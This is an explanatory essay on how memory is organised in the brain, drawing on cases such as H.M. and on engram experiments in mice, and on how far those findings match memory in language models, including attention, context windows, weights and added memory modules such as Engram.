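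Scoville and Milner (1957), in *Loss of Recent Memory After Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions*, tested H.M. and eight other patients one and a half to four years after similar operations. Memory was impaired whenever the removal reached the front of the hippocampus, and patients who had lost more of the hippocampus seemed to have lost more memory. The surgeon's rough estimate was that the largest removals extended about 8 cm from the tip of the temporal lobe, but a 1993 scan showed that H.M.'s extended a little over 5 cm and that roughly half of his hippocampal region was gone.

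Squire and Wixted point out that H.M.'s injury was too large to show what the hippocampus does by itself. R.B., who lost blood flow to his brain in 1978, is a better case. An examination of his brain after his death showed damage on both sides to one section of the hippocampus, CA1. His memory was clearly impaired but much better than H.M.'s, so the cortex around the hippocampus must matter too. Damage to parts of the thalamus, which connects with these regions, produces the same basic kind of amnesia. H.M.'s case therefore identified one part of a larger memory system.

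### Several kinds of memory

H.M. could hold information in mind for about 30 seconds, according to *From Phineas Gage and Monsieur Leborgne to H.M.* This ability is called *working memory*, and we use it to remember a phone number while dialling. H.M. also learned to trace a shape while seeing his hand only in a mirror. He improved over several days but did not remember practising.

Neal Cohen and Larry Squire found that people with amnesia learned to read mirror-reversed words at a normal rate, although they remembered little about the task or the words. This showed that movement skills were not a special case, as researchers had first thought. Findings like this led to the distinction between *declarative memory*, which holds facts and events that a person can consciously recall, and *non-declarative memory*, which includes skills and habits. A person can acquire a declarative memory from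 a single experience, whereas skills usually take many repetitions. *Behavioral Signatures of Memory Resources for Language* notes that skills show only in changed behaviour.

Declarative memory has two forms. *Episodic memory* is for events in one's own life, and *semantic memory* is for general knowledge, such as the meaning of a word or the capital of France. After the operation, H.M. could not form either kind normally, but he kept the semantic knowledge he already had.

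| Kind of memory | Example | H.M. after the operation |
|---|---|---|
| Working | Keeping a phone number in mind | Intact |
| Episodic | Remembering yesterday's visitor | Could not form new memories, and lost some old ones |
| Semantic | Knowing what a word means | Kept old knowledge but could not learn normally |
| Skills (non-declarative) | Drawing in a mirror | Could still learn |

H.M.'s case is only half of a double dissociation, because skill learning might just be harder to damage than memory for events. Barbara Knowlton and colleagues found the other half in 1996. People with Parkinson's disease had trouble learning to predict the weather from patterns of cards but remembered the training session well. People with amnesia learned the predictions normally at first but remembered little about the session.

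### A fast store and a slow one

James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed in 1995 that the brain needs two learning systems because one system cannot easily be both fast and stable, a theory called *complementary learning systems*. As Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues (2026) summarise the theory in *Position: Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents*, the hippocampus quickly stores separate experiences, while the cortex gradually learns what many experiences have in common.

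A simple learning rule shows the problem:

*new estimate = old estimate + η × (latest experience − old estimate)*

Suppose someone estimates the probability that a dog will be friendly at 0.9, and then a dog bites them, which counts as 0. With a learning rate *η* of 0.5, the estimate falls to 0.45, so one bite halves an estimate built on years of meeting friendly dogs. With a rate of 0.01, it falls only to 0.891. The lower rate protects the general knowledge, but the person also needs to remember this particular dog, and a separate fast store can hold that memory.

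The fast store has to keep similar events apart, which is easier if each event uses few cells. Earlier studies found that only 2–4% of the main cells in the dentate gyrus, the part of the hippocampus where much of its input arrives, are active when an animal is in any one place. If two places each activate a random 3% of the cells, about 3% of the cells active in one place will also be active in the other, compared with about 30% if each place activated 30%.

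McClelland and colleagues supported their argument with artificial networks. One network, already trained on several birds and fish, had to learn about penguins, which are birds but swim and can't fly. Training it on penguins alone was quick but badly damaged what it had learned about the other animals. Mixing penguins with the familiar animals took longer but did little damage. In the theory, the brain does this mixing through *replay*, in which the hippocampus repeatedly reactivates recent experiences, often during sleep, and the cortex learns from them a little at a time.

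NYU Langone Health's *Newfound 'Switchboard' Helps the Brain Form New Memories Without Forgetting Older Ones* (2026) describes CA1 cells in mice that carry signals between brain regions while the animal is awake and are active again in sleep, during brief bursts called sharp-wave ripples. These recordings fit the idea that the cells help the cortex learn, but recordings alone can't show that they do.

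### Why older memories often survive

H.M. remembered his early life much better than the period just before the operation, a pattern doctors call *graded retrograde amnesia*. If the hippocampus permanently stored all memories, the early ones should have disappeared too. Squire and Wixted take the fact that he remembered old facts and events well as a sign that permanent memories are stored elsewhere, presumably in the cortex.

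Accounts differ on how far back H.M.'s memory loss went. *Memory and the Medial Temporal Lobe* reports intact memory for events more than 19 months before surgery, but H.M. had also forgotten the death of a favourite uncle three years before it. This makes a sharp boundary doubtful, though one forgotten death doesn't overturn the general pattern.

Researchers also dispute what the gradient means. On the standard account, the cortex gradually takes over until it can support a memory without the hippocampus. Lynn Nadel and Morris Moscovitch argued in 1997 that vivid memories of events always need the hippocampus. In their view, older memories survive partial damage to the hippocampus because repeated recall has left more traces of them there. They also argued that facts can survive in the cortex without the detail of the original event. The best test would be to see whether someone with no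 working hippocampus can still relive a distant event in detail.

That test is hard to run. H.M. kept some hippocampal tissue, which could have supported his old memories if it still worked. Scans don't establish how much of the remaining tissue works. Squire and Wixted note that a hippocampus that has shrunk by about 40% may have lost nearly all its neurons, because the tissue collapses without disappearing. A story that a patient has told many times is also a poor test of whether he remembers the event itself.

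The review *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward* describes mouse experiments in which newly grown cells reorganised connections within the hippocampus and made memories less precise. A memory can therefore lose detail without moving to the cortex.

### Where the cortex keeps concepts

In *semantic dementia*, disease gradually destroys the front of the temporal lobes, and people lose the meanings of words and things. Someone may no longer know what a zebra is, whether they see a picture or hear the name. Their speech stays fluent and fairly grammatical. Early in the disease, they often remember recent events in their lives quite well, whereas H.M. forgot recent events but largely kept his knowledge of what words mean.

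People with semantic dementia usually lose specific knowledge before general knowledge. They may call a zebra a horse, and later just an animal. When asked to draw a duck from memory, some give it four legs, as if they still know what animals are usually like but not how ducks differ.

In 2007, Karalyn Patterson, Peter Nestor and Timothy Rogers described a *hub-and-spoke* account of how the brain stores concepts. The spokes are regions that deal with particular kinds of information, such as colour, sound or how to use an object. The hub, at the front of the temporal lobes, combines this information into a single concept. A lemon looks more like a tennis ball than like a banana, so grouping them by appearance alone would put the lemon with the ball. A hub can combine appearance with taste and use, and so represent lemons and bananas as similar.

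The rival view is that direct links between the spokes are enough without a hub. On this view, it is hard to explain why damage centred on one region affects knowledge of all kinds, although the disease has often spread by the time doctors can study it. Removing the front of one temporal lobe to treat epilepsy usually causes much milder problems with meaning than the disease does. Supporters of the hub reply that it spans both sides of the brain, so one side can partly make up for losing the other. On either view, a concept depends on several regions, and the dispute is over whether one of them is essential to all concepts.

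### Lashley's search for a memory

Karl Lashley spent decades looking for the place where a single memory is stored. He trained rats to find their way through mazes, damaged different parts of the cortex, and checked what the rats had forgotten. He found that the amount of cortex he damaged mattered more than its location, and concluded that memory is spread across the cortex and that different areas contribute equally.

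Walter Hunter in 1930 and Donald Hebb in 1949 proposed instead that a memory is distributed, but that each area stores a different feature of it. Squire and Wixted call this the more modern explanation. A rat might know a maze by sight, by touch and by the turns it has to make. If it loses the visual part, it can still use the others, but the more parts it loses, the worse it does. Lashley's results would look much the same under either explanation, because his method measured overall performance and could not identify what each area had stored.

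### Switching on a memory with light

To find out which cells take part in one memory, researchers needed to label those cells while an animal was learning. Liu, Ramirez and colleagues (2012), in *Optogenetic stimulation of a hippocampal engram activates fear memory recall*, did this in mice. A gene called *c-fos* switches on in recently active cells. The researchers linked it to the production of a protein that makes a cell fire under blue light, and restricted the protein to the dentate gyrus. The drug doxycycline blocked the labelling, so they could choose when it happened. The experiment had three stages:

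1. With the drug in their diet, the mice spent five days getting used to box A, with the light sometimes on. They rarely froze, which is what mice do when afraid.
2. Off the drug, they heard a tone and received shocks in box B. The cells active at the time made the light-sensitive protein.
3. Back on the drug, they returned to box A, where nothing bad had happened. When the light came on, they froze.

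| Group | Time spent freezing under the light |
|---|---|
| Shocked in box B, light on one side of the brain | About 15% |
| The same, with a shorter period off the drug | About 25% |
| Shocked in box B, light on both sides | About 35% |
| Visited box B without shocks | No increase |
| Shocked, but labelled cells did not respond to light | No increase |
| Cells labelled in box C, shocks in box B | No significant increase |

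The last group is the most important control. These mice had a frightening memory and light-sensitive cells, but those cells had been active in a different place from the one where the mice were frightened. The effect therefore depended on which cells the light activated. In a separate check, the cells active in box C and those active in box B overlapped no more than expected by chance.

Mice that return to the box where they received shocks typically freeze about 60% of the time, and the strongest effect of the light was a little over half of that. We also can't tell from freezing whether the mouse recalled the box or just felt afraid. The researchers think the labelled cells represent the place, and that the fear depends on a connection between this information and the amygdala. If so, the cells they activated hold only part of the memory.

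Liu and colleagues showed that activating the cells is sufficient for some recall, but not that recall needs them. They suspected that CA1 could provide another route to recall. Later work described in the dentate gyrus review found that silencing such cells weakened a fear memory. In another experiment, stimulating the dentate gyrus brought back memories from infancy that adult mice had apparently forgotten. An animal's failure to recall something is therefore poor evidence that the memory is gone.

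### One memory in many regions

Roy, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Brain-wide mapping reveals that engrams for a single memory are distributed*, looked for the rest of a fear memory. They counted recently active cells in 247 brain regions of 7 mice that had stayed in their home cage, 10 that had just learned to fear a box and 9 that had just recalled that fear. They then gave each region an *engram index*, which is high if learning activates many more cells than staying in the home cage does, and recall activates about as many as learning.

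The index identified 117 regions as likely to hold part of the memory, just under half of those the researchers examined. The index is based on cell counts, which could be similar in learning and recall even if different cells were active. The researchers therefore labelled cells during learning and checked which became active again three days later. In 88 regions, more of the labelled cells became active again than expected by chance. The two analyses gave consistent results for about 60% of the regions.

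The strongest evidence covers far fewer regions. The researchers used light to reactivate labelled cells in 12 regions, and mice froze when this was done in nine of them. Two of the nine, CA1 and part of the amygdala, were already known engram sites. The other seven were new and included parts of the thalamus, hypothalamus and brainstem. Activating randomly labelled cells in these regions did not make the mice freeze. Reactivating labelled cells had no effect in the remaining three regions, which were the primary visual cortex, the area for whisker touch and one part of the thalamus.

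Next, the researchers gave the labelled cells a receptor that responds to a drug, which let them activate several regions at once. Mice froze more when the drug activated cells in both CA1 and the amygdala than in CA1 alone, and more still when the researchers added a region of the thalamus. This brought recall to about its natural level, and adding a fourth region made no further difference. Several regions evidently contribute to normal recall.

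How much of the memory each region stores is less clear. When the researchers activated the labelled CA1 cells, activity also rose in 5 of the 15 other regions they checked, so activating one region could start recall by triggering the memory elsewhere. One of the seven new sites, the periaqueductal grey, is also known to produce freezing. The random-cell control makes it less likely that the light triggered freezing directly, but it can't show that the site stores information about the box.

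These results partly support Lashley. A single memory seems to involve many regions, but the regions aren't interchangeable. The results may also help explain why he couldn't find a single site, although he studied a different kind of memory in a different animal. Only one of the seven new regions is in the cortex, and his operations would have left most of the others in place.

### How new memories can spare old ones

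Memories stored in the same brain regions often share some cells, so learning something new could damage an old memory. This often happens in artificial networks, where researchers call it *catastrophic forgetting*. Separate fast and slow stores should reduce the problem, but the hippocampus still has to keep its own memories apart.

The Transmitter's *How brains prevent ‘catastrophic forgetting’* (2026) reports a computer model in which inhibition acts on particular dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives its inputs. This lets different parts of a dendrite do different work, and lets overlapping groups of cells form new memories without erasing existing ones. The proposed mechanism is biologically realistic, but no experiment has yet confirmed it.

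The NYU team recorded from hundreds of neurons at once while six mice ran along a track for water. About a quarter of CA1 cells carried most of the signals arriving from CA3, another part of the hippocampus. The same cells fired in a different pattern when CA1 sent signals to the retrosplenial cortex, which is important for navigation. Incoming and outgoing signals therefore stayed separate although they used many of the same cells, much like the separate subspaces that Saha and colleagues found in artificial networks. The researchers suggest that this arrangement protects older memories in the cortex. Testing this directly would require disturbing the patterns and checking whether older memories are impaired.

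The brain could also keep some connections in reserve. In adult mice, about 30% of the connections in the cortex are normally silent, according to SciTechDaily's *Super Bizarre*, an account of work at MIT. These connections lack one of the two receptors they need to pass on a signal. The researchers activated them by pairing a chemical signal with a brief electrical one. If learning does the same, a new memory could use these connections without changing established ones, but the experiment doesn't show that mice use them in this way.

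Protection may also have a drawback. HotNews.ro's *Cum știe creierul tău că ai renovat casa* describes a Spanish study of inhibition in the dentate gyrus of mice. With less inhibition than usual, the mice behaved as if they recalled events in more detail. But in the researchers' computer model, low inhibition helped only when there was little to remember, so the best amount depends on the task.

### Whether memory and processing are separate parts

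Memory in the brain is modular, with different kinds of memory depending on different regions. For example, an injury can leave a person unable to remember new facts and events without affecting their skills. The stages of processing also depend on different regions. The hippocampus is needed to form a lasting memory of an event, but not to hold a number in mind for a few seconds. A single memory, however, is usually distributed over several regions.

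Some philosophers and neuroscientists object that this still treats memory too much like a component. An ordinary computer has a processor and a separate memory, and data moves between them. Piccinini (2025) argues in *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought* that evidence from neuroscience rules out theories in which thought runs on this kind of digital hardware. In the brain, a change in the connection between two cells can store information about the past, and the same connection affects how the cells process the next signal. If so, the brain does not fetch the memory from a separate place before using it.

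The objection is strongest for knowledge in the cortex. Some people who lose colour vision through brain damage can no longer picture colours either, which suggests that seeing and remembering colour use some of the same tissue. Researchers have also changed how they separate memory from other abilities. In 1881 the psychologist Théodule Ribot classed aphasia as a memory disorder, because patients had lost their memory for words. Neuroscientists now class it as a language disorder, and the cortical networks for language and reasoning presumably contain much of the knowledge they use.

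The objection is weaker against the division seen in H.M. He could perceive, reason and hold a conversation but could not remember it later, so the system that forms new declarative memories must be at least partly separate from the systems that support these other abilities. The separation may still be incomplete, because researchers still dispute whether the perirhinal cortex, which lies beside the hippocampus and was badly damaged in H.M., also helps people perceive complex objects.

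## Where memory in networks matches memory in brains and where it does not

Memory in networks and memory in brains can match in *behaviour*, in *algorithm* (the steps that produce the behaviour) or in physical *layout*, and a match at one level doesn't guarantee a match at another. For example, a paper address book and a phone's contacts list both supply a number when someone looks up a name, and both may use alphabetical order, but one stores the entries in ink and the other in electric charge.

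This is how an ordinary language model, with no added memory, compares with a brain on seven properties:

| Property | Language model | Brain | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate stores for different kinds of memory | Activations hold the prompt, but facts and skills share the weights | Events, facts and skills depend partly on different regions | Slight |
| Fast and slow learning | Uses a new fact in the prompt at once, but learns slowly in training | The hippocampus learns quickly and the cortex slowly | Behaviour |
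| Retrieval from a partial cue | Compares a query with stored keys | A cue can bring back the rest of a memory | Behaviour, possibly algorithm |
| One memory over many units | Recall of a fact depends on parts in many layers | Recall of a fear depends on several regions | Layout, loosely |
| Selective loss after damage | Damage can remove rare facts and spare logic | Damage can block new memories and spare skills | Behaviour, loosely |
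| Consolidation | None once training ends | The cortex seems to take over some memories gradually | None |
| Learning without losing old memories | New training can erase old abilities | People usually keep what they knew | Poor, though mixing old and new material may help both |

Even the match in fast learning is limited. A model loses a fact from its prompt as soon as the text is gone, whereas a person can remember a single event for years.

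### Keys and values

Retrieval from a cue offers the best case for a shared algorithm. Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025), in *Key-value memory in the brain*, argue that the brain, like a transformer, stores each memory as a pair: a key for finding it and a value that holds its content. One of the earliest models of this kind, which Teuvo Kohonen published in 1972, stores pairs of vectors by adding up their products:

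*M = Σₙ kₙᵀvₙ*

*M* is a table of connection strengths between key units and value units. The rule strengthens a connection when the units at both ends are active together, which is a rough description of how connections between brain neurons change. To recall something, the memory multiplies a query *q* by *M*:

*qM = Σₙ (q · kₙ) vₙ*

As in an MLP layer, the output is a weighted sum of the values. Suppose one memory has the key (1, 0) and the value (10, 0), and another has the key (0.6, 0.8) and the value (0, 10). The query (1, 0) matches the first key with a strength of 1 and the second with a strength of 0.6, so interference from the second memory makes the output (10, 6) instead of (10, 0).

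Attention in a transformer uses the same weighted sum but adds a step that separates similar memories:

*output = Σₙ αₙvₙ*, where *αₙ = exp(q · kₙ / √D) / Σⱼ exp(q · kⱼ / √D)*

*D* is the number of entries in a key. The exponentials exaggerate differences between matches. If training has made the queries long enough for the two scaled matches to be 10 and 6, the weights are 0.98 and 0.02, and the output is about (9.8, 0.2), with almost none of the intrusion left.

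Gershman and colleagues propose that the hippocampus stores keys, which are used to find memories, and the cortex stores values, which hold their content. This division is useful because keys need to be easy to tell apart, while values need to be accurate. When the researchers trained a tiny model to recall two classes of object, the keys for the two classes moved far apart, while the values came to represent the features of each object.

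Some experiments on animals and people fit the proposal. In one, rats learned to expect a shock in box A. A day later they froze in box A but not in box B, and a week later they froze in both. Briefly returning them to box A restored the distinction, except in rats with hippocampal damage. We'd expect this if the damaged rats had lost the keys to particular memories. People often sense that they know an answer before they can produce it, and can judge whether they know it faster than they can give it. A brain could do this by matching the question to a key without retrieving the value. But people could also judge from the familiarity of the question's words, without any separate key.

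H.M.'s old memories are harder to explain, unless his surviving tissue held enough of the keys or the cortex has its own way of finding long-established knowledge. Gershman and colleagues call the links they draw "speculative", and they note that nobody has tested their prediction that *repulsion* should be reversible. In repulsion, the hippocampus gradually comes to represent the stretch shared by two overlapping routes differently for each route.

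### A transformer and a model of the hippocampus

A second argument for a shared algorithm starts from a model that neuroscientists built to explain the hippocampus. The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine (TEM) moves around a grid and predicts what it will find next. If it starts at a cat and moves north to a dog, east to a frog, south to a pig and then west, it should predict the cat, even if it has never taken that last step. To do so, it must have learned that these four moves lead back to the start.

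TEM represents its location as a vector *g* and its sensory input as a vector *x*. It stores the product of every entry of *g* with every entry of *x*, so it can later use a location to retrieve the input it last received there, or an input to retrieve the location where that input last occurred.

Whittington, Warren and Behrens (2021), in *Relating transformers to models and neural representations of the hippocampal formation*, worked out what happens when TEM uses its current location *gₜ* to recall a sight. The result is

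*x̂ = Σ_τ c_τ (gₜ · g_τ) x_τ*

where *g_τ* and *x_τ* are the location and sight at an earlier moment *τ*. The number *c_τ* depends on how large the entries of those two vectors are. If it is the same for every memory, this is attention without the exponential step. Past locations are the keys, past sights are the values and the current location is the query.

The derivation simplifies TEM a little by using one retrieval step with no non-linear function, whereas the original model repeats the step several times and applies a non-linear function each time. The assumption about *c_τ* is a guess, though a sensible one, because without it retrieval would be biased towards some memories for no good reason.

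Whittington and colleagues then built a transformer to match. They made three changes to the usual design:

- The queries and keys use only position, and the values use only what the model sees.
- The model can look back only at places it has already visited.
- It calculates each position from the previous one and the direction of travel, instead of using a fixed code for first, second, third and so on.

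After training, some position units resembled *grid cells*, neurons near the hippocampus that fire when an animal is at any of several regularly spaced points across a room. The units that compare the query with stored keys resembled *place cells*, neurons in the hippocampus that fire when the animal is in one particular spot. Like many place cells, these units switched to unrelated spots when the model entered a new environment.

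This result is impressive because the researchers derived the mathematical link as well as finding similar activity. They stress that they aren't inferring a close relationship merely from similar-looking units. But the link is between a modified transformer and a *model* of the hippocampus. Ordinary language models compute their queries and keys from the content of the text and don't usually work out their position by adding up movements, so the result doesn't show that a chatbot has grid cells.

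Language is another problem for the comparison. People with severe hippocampal damage can still talk and understand speech, so the hippocampus can't be doing for human language what attention does for a language model. Whittington and colleagues suggest that short-term memory cells in the cortex might play that role instead. This is possible, but it would make the hippocampal model less relevant to language models.

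The key-value formula describes both attention, which works on the current text, and MLP layers, which hold what the model learned in training, so we can't use it to work out which of the two corresponds to the hippocampus. Networks and brains may use the same algorithm, but their layouts differ if Gershman and colleagues are right that the brain keeps keys and values in different regions. Each neuron in an MLP layer has its key and its value side by side.

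### Whether forgotten things are still there

Gershman and colleagues think people forget mostly because the brain fails to retrieve memories, and that it rarely loses them. In one experiment they cite, people learned where words belonged on a display. Over time, they recalled fewer locations, but they recalled those as precisely as before. Forgetting also depends on what else competes for retrieval. When people tried to recall the list of words before the most recent one, their recall depended on the length of that earlier list but not on the length of the most recent one.

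Networks might forget in the same way. Kazuki Irie and colleagues showed that a linear layer trained by the usual method ends up with the weights

*W = W₀ + Σₙ xₙᵀeₙ*

*W₀* is the layer's starting weights, *xₙ* is its input at training step *n*, and *eₙ* is the correction that step made. This has the same form as Kohonen's sum, with past inputs as keys and past corrections as values, so on this view the layer still contains what it learned at every training step.

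Gershman and colleagues trained a network with 64 hidden neurons to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, and then to tell T-shirts from trousers. After the second task, its accuracy on the digits fell from about 99% to about 9%. Guessing among its four possible answers would give 25%, so the network was presumably labelling many digits as clothes. The researchers then multiplied every key from the digit training by a number greater than 1, and the network could recognise digits again without further training. They compare this with experiments in which light reactivates "silent" memories in mice.

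The comparison is weaker than it looks because restoring the network's memory required information from outside the network. If the digit lessons changed the weights by a total of *A* and the clothes lessons by *B*, the finished weights are *W₀ + A + B*. Multiplying the digit keys by 2 adds a second copy of *A*, giving *W₀ + 2A + B*. Nobody can work out *A* from the finished weights alone. For example, if a digit lesson raised a weight by 0.3 and a clothes lesson lowered it by 0.3, the weight would end up as if neither had happened. The researchers could restore the memory because they had a record of the training. In the mouse experiments, light activates labelled cells but doesn't supply missing connections, so the animal's brain must still contain what it needs for recall.

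### The context window and working memory

Many people compare a model's *context window*, the text it can use at one time, with human working memory. Both hold material needed for the current task, and both work less well when there is more to keep track of. Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, tested 15 language models from three families on the *N-back task*, a standard test for people that involves judging whether each letter in a series matches the one *N* places earlier.

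The models' median sensitivity, which is 0 for guessing, fell as *N* rose, from 2.57 at *N* = 1 to 0.52 at *N* = 6. They also made a typically human mistake. When comparing letters two places apart, they wrongly accepted 79% of letters that matched the letter one or three places back, but only 4% of letters with no such nearby match.

People might make these mistakes because they have forgotten some of the letters, but a model still has every letter in its prompt. In the 2026 study, when the models missed a true match, the attention heads that mattered most attended to the wrong letter in only 7–16% of cases. The models usually retrieved the correct letter, but other letters then interfered with their answers. *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models* (Gong and Zhang, 2024) had instead attributed such mistakes to attention being spread too thinly.

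When the models mistook a match at a nearby position for a correct one, attention usually favoured the wrong letter. Yet in 95% of these errors on the two-back task, a simple classifier could detect from the model's activity that the match was in the wrong position, so the model had this information but didn't use it.

Gong then removed half of the information identifying each earlier letter except the correct one. This raised sensitivity by a median of 0.60, while sharpening the attention of the main heads raised it by only 0.05. The largest model improved from 1.60 to 3.38 on the three-back task. The procedure can test the cause of the models' errors, but it can't be used to fix them in practice because it requires knowing the correct letter beforehand.

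Some psychologists explain human errors in the same way, as interference between items that are all still available. So the models and humans may share a rough algorithm as well as similar behaviour. But Gong also trained small transformers on the task from scratch, and those with two layers showed no decline as *N* rose. The limit seems to come from what large language models have learned, and is not inherent to transformers. Humans probably could not eliminate it so completely through training.

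*A Language Model with Limited Memory Capacity Captures Interference (2023)* points out that, in the theories of human sentence processing it discusses, bringing another item into focus takes effort and sometimes fails. A transformer, by contrast, compares the current word with all the earlier ones many times in parallel, and even GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads.

A context window can also hold a whole day's conversation word for word. A person would rely on episodic memory for that, not working memory. Some researchers compare learning from a prompt with episodic memory. The context window serves some functions of both kinds of memory and has no obvious counterpart to the brain's division between them.

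### The weights and long-term memory

A network's weights are most like long-term memory when that memory is general knowledge in the cortex. Networks and the cortex both build up such knowledge slowly from many examples, and each probably stores it in the same connections it uses to process new input.

The comparison with brains works badly for the rest of long-term memory. A model keeps both facts and skills in its weights, whereas the brain partly separates them. The weights also stay fixed while someone uses the model, so without some added system it won't remember a conversation a week later. The amnesic patient H.M. had a similar problem, but unlike a model with fixed weights, he could still acquire skills. And when a model recites a passage, it doesn't recall reading it.

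Different kinds of learning might still change different parts of the weights. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers*, come closest to testing this. They taught an 8-billion-parameter language model five kinds of material: invented words, new facts, rules about when to respond in a certain way, causes and effects, and procedures with steps in a fixed order. They used *LoRA*, which freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them. They placed the additions in an early, middle or late quarter of the layers, or in all layers.

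They measured how well the model learned each item, how well it transferred this to new cases, and whether it held back when the lesson didn't apply. The table shows the first two scores:

| Kind of learning | Region | Learned: region / all layers | Transferred: region / all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | Early | 97.2% / 99.7% | 40.6% / 84.9% |
| Facts | Late | 52.1% / 89.6% | 63.1% / 82.0% |
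| Response rules | Middle | 88.0% / 94.0% | 90.4% / 94.2% |
| Causes | Middle | 98.5% / 100.0% | 68.0% / 80.2% |
| Procedures | Middle | 75.6% / 82.7% | 62.4% / 68.7% |

The best region varied with the kind of learning. For facts, late layers outperformed early ones by 42.7 points in transfer. For response rules, late layers were slightly better for learning what to do (93.1%), but middle layers were much better for learning when not to do it. The main differences remained when each arrangement had roughly the same number of trainable weights.

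Training every layer gave the best scores for learning and transfer in all five cases, but it sometimes made the model apply a lesson too widely. With invented words, the model correctly avoided applying the lesson 68.0% of the time when only the early layers had changed, and 39.7% of the time when all of them had. Confining a lesson to one region can therefore be useful, but the results give no sign that any kind of learning belongs to one region alone.

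The researchers repeated the tests on four more models from other families. Facts transferred better from late layers than from early ones in all five models. But overall, the kind of learning explained 25.0% of the variation in the patterns, and the choice of model explained 34.2%. If each kind of learning had its own place in transformers, as forming new memories of events does in people, we would expect the kind of learning to explain more of the variation than the choice of model did. This comparison is slightly unfair, since the researchers had chosen the amount of training to suit the first model.

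The separate locations for facts and procedures in this study do not correspond to declarative and non-declarative memory. The procedures were lists of steps that the model read in text. A person could learn such a list and repeat it aloud, so it would count as declarative memory, not as a skill.

A model doesn't necessarily keep facts in the layers where it learns them best. Meng and colleagues traced the recall of existing facts mainly to middle layers, not late ones. Ramnauth and Scassellati say that their results don't amount to strict modularity, and describe them as a map of how the effects of changes depend on where the changes are made.

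### Damage and spread-out memories

A single memory involves many parts in both brains and models, but the parts may play different roles in the two. In a mouse's fear memory, one region may represent the box where the mouse learned the fear, and another the fear itself. Bandarkar and colleagues linked scattered experts to a fact, but nobody knows whether those experts supply different aspects of the fact or all contribute to the same answer.

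Some methods would make any memory look spread out. Kwon and colleagues define a memory in a network as the set of weight changes that an experience causes across all the layers, then calculate each layer's part in turn. This is a reasonable way to extract a memory, but it can't test whether the memory needed all those layers.

Damage has partly similar effects in networks and brains. The low-curvature edit most impaired a language model's recall of rare facts, and people with semantic dementia lose specific knowledge before general knowledge. Both patterns may arise simply because fewer experiences support rare or specific knowledge. If so, we'd expect the same pattern in almost any system that learns from examples, and it would be weak evidence of a special resemblance to brains.

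H.M.'s amnesia has no clear equivalent in neural networks. The brain contains its own machinery for learning, whereas the program that changes a model's weights during training runs outside the network. Removing part of the network therefore couldn't stop all new learning while leaving old knowledge intact. This is perhaps the largest difference in layout, and the usual part-by-part comparison tends to miss it.

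### Memory modules that engineers add

Engineers can give a model some of the missing properties by adding a separate memory, but this isn't evidence that networks become brain-like by themselves.

Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, describe such a memory, which they built mostly at the Chinese company DeepSeek and named Engram. It is a huge table of vectors. At two of the model's 30 layers, Engram takes the last two or three tokens, converts them into row numbers by a fixed formula, and fetches the vectors in those rows. The model then decides how much of the result to use:

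*α = σ(h · k / √d)*

Here *h* is the model's current vector at that position and *k* comes from the fetched memory, both rescaled to a standard size. Each has *d* entries, and *σ* turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. If the fetched memory doesn't fit the context, *α* is close to 0 and the memory has little effect.

The researchers compared two models, each with 26.7 billion parameters. One was an ordinary mixture-of-experts model. In the other, an Engram table of 5.7 billion parameters replaced 17 of the 72 optional experts in each layer. The Engram model did better on nearly every test. Surprisingly for a memory, the table raised scores more on a set of difficult reasoning tasks (from 50.9% to 55.9%) than on a test of little-known facts (from 19.2% to 19.4%). The researchers' explanation is that ordinary models use several early layers to recognise names such as "Diana, Princess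 of Wales", and that a table can do this instead, leaving more layers for reasoning.

When Cheng and colleagues switched the table off, the model kept 29–44% of its performance on factual tests but 81–93% on reading comprehension, where the answer is in the passage. The pattern resembles that of a patient who has lost old knowledge but can still follow a story. The researchers warn that the model had never trained without the table, so removing it may disrupt the model in other ways. They still conclude that the model keeps its knowledge mainly in the table, which goes further than the test supports. The table responds most strongly at the end of names and set phrases, so without it the model may fail to recognise whom a question is about, even if other weights hold the answer.

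Despite its name, Engram has little in common with a brain's engram. It learns along with the rest of the model during training, so it doesn't provide a fast-learning store beside a slow one. It also needs almost exact wording. Changing a capital letter makes no difference, but changing a word sends the lookup to different rows. A brain can recover a memory from part of it, and ordinary attention is closer to the brain in this respect.

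A model's lookup memory can take in new facts later. *EngramEdit (2026)* made 2,000 factual changes to a model, one after another, by updating 9,253 entries in this memory. Recalling a changed fact then depended mainly on the few updates linked to the words for its subject. The control used random updates that weren't matched for size, so this result is only suggestive. Still, updating the memory is a tidier way to add facts than changing weights that the whole model uses.

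However, knowledge that is stored separately isn't necessarily used separately. *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking (2026)* gradually damaged a memory that had been added to a model. Over a wide range of damage, the model could still recall single facts but could no longer combine two of them to reach an answer. A test of simple recall could therefore underestimate the damage.

Other systems save notes on past conversations and retrieve them when needed. *RecMem (2026)* divides these notes into "subconscious", "episodic" and "semantic" memories. Removing the subconscious store lowered its score from 81.1 to 51.9, while removing the episodic store lowered it only to 79.9. The subconscious store held the original conversations, so in human terms it was arguably the most episodic of the three. Names from psychology reflect what the designers had in mind and can be a poor guide to what a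 store does.

Dorovatas, Schwerin and their co-authors propose combining these approaches in a framework where a working memory holds the current task, a long-term memory quickly stores new experiences, and a core model changes only occasionally. Between tasks, the system would replay its stored experiences and train the core model on what they have in common. They acknowledge basing the design on the hippocampus and cortex, and on how computers manage fast and slow storage.

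They give good reasons for wanting both kinds of learning. If the core model never changes, its store of notes either grows without limit or loses detail as the system compresses it. If the store is itself a network that keeps learning, the forgetting happens there instead. But they report no experiment showing that their proposed system works as a whole.

### Experiments that would test the comparison

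The most informative test would be to train a network that was not designed to have separate memory systems and see whether it develops them. The network could keep some internal state from one day of simulated experience to the next. Some information would appear once and be useful later, such as where an object was that morning, while other patterns would emerge only over months. The case for convergence would be far stronger than it is now if the network developed a fast-changing part for single events and a slow one for general patterns, if damage to each impaired only its own kind of memory, and if the same split appeared from different random starts. If the network did equally well with a single mixed store, the brain's division would look more like a result of its own biology or history.

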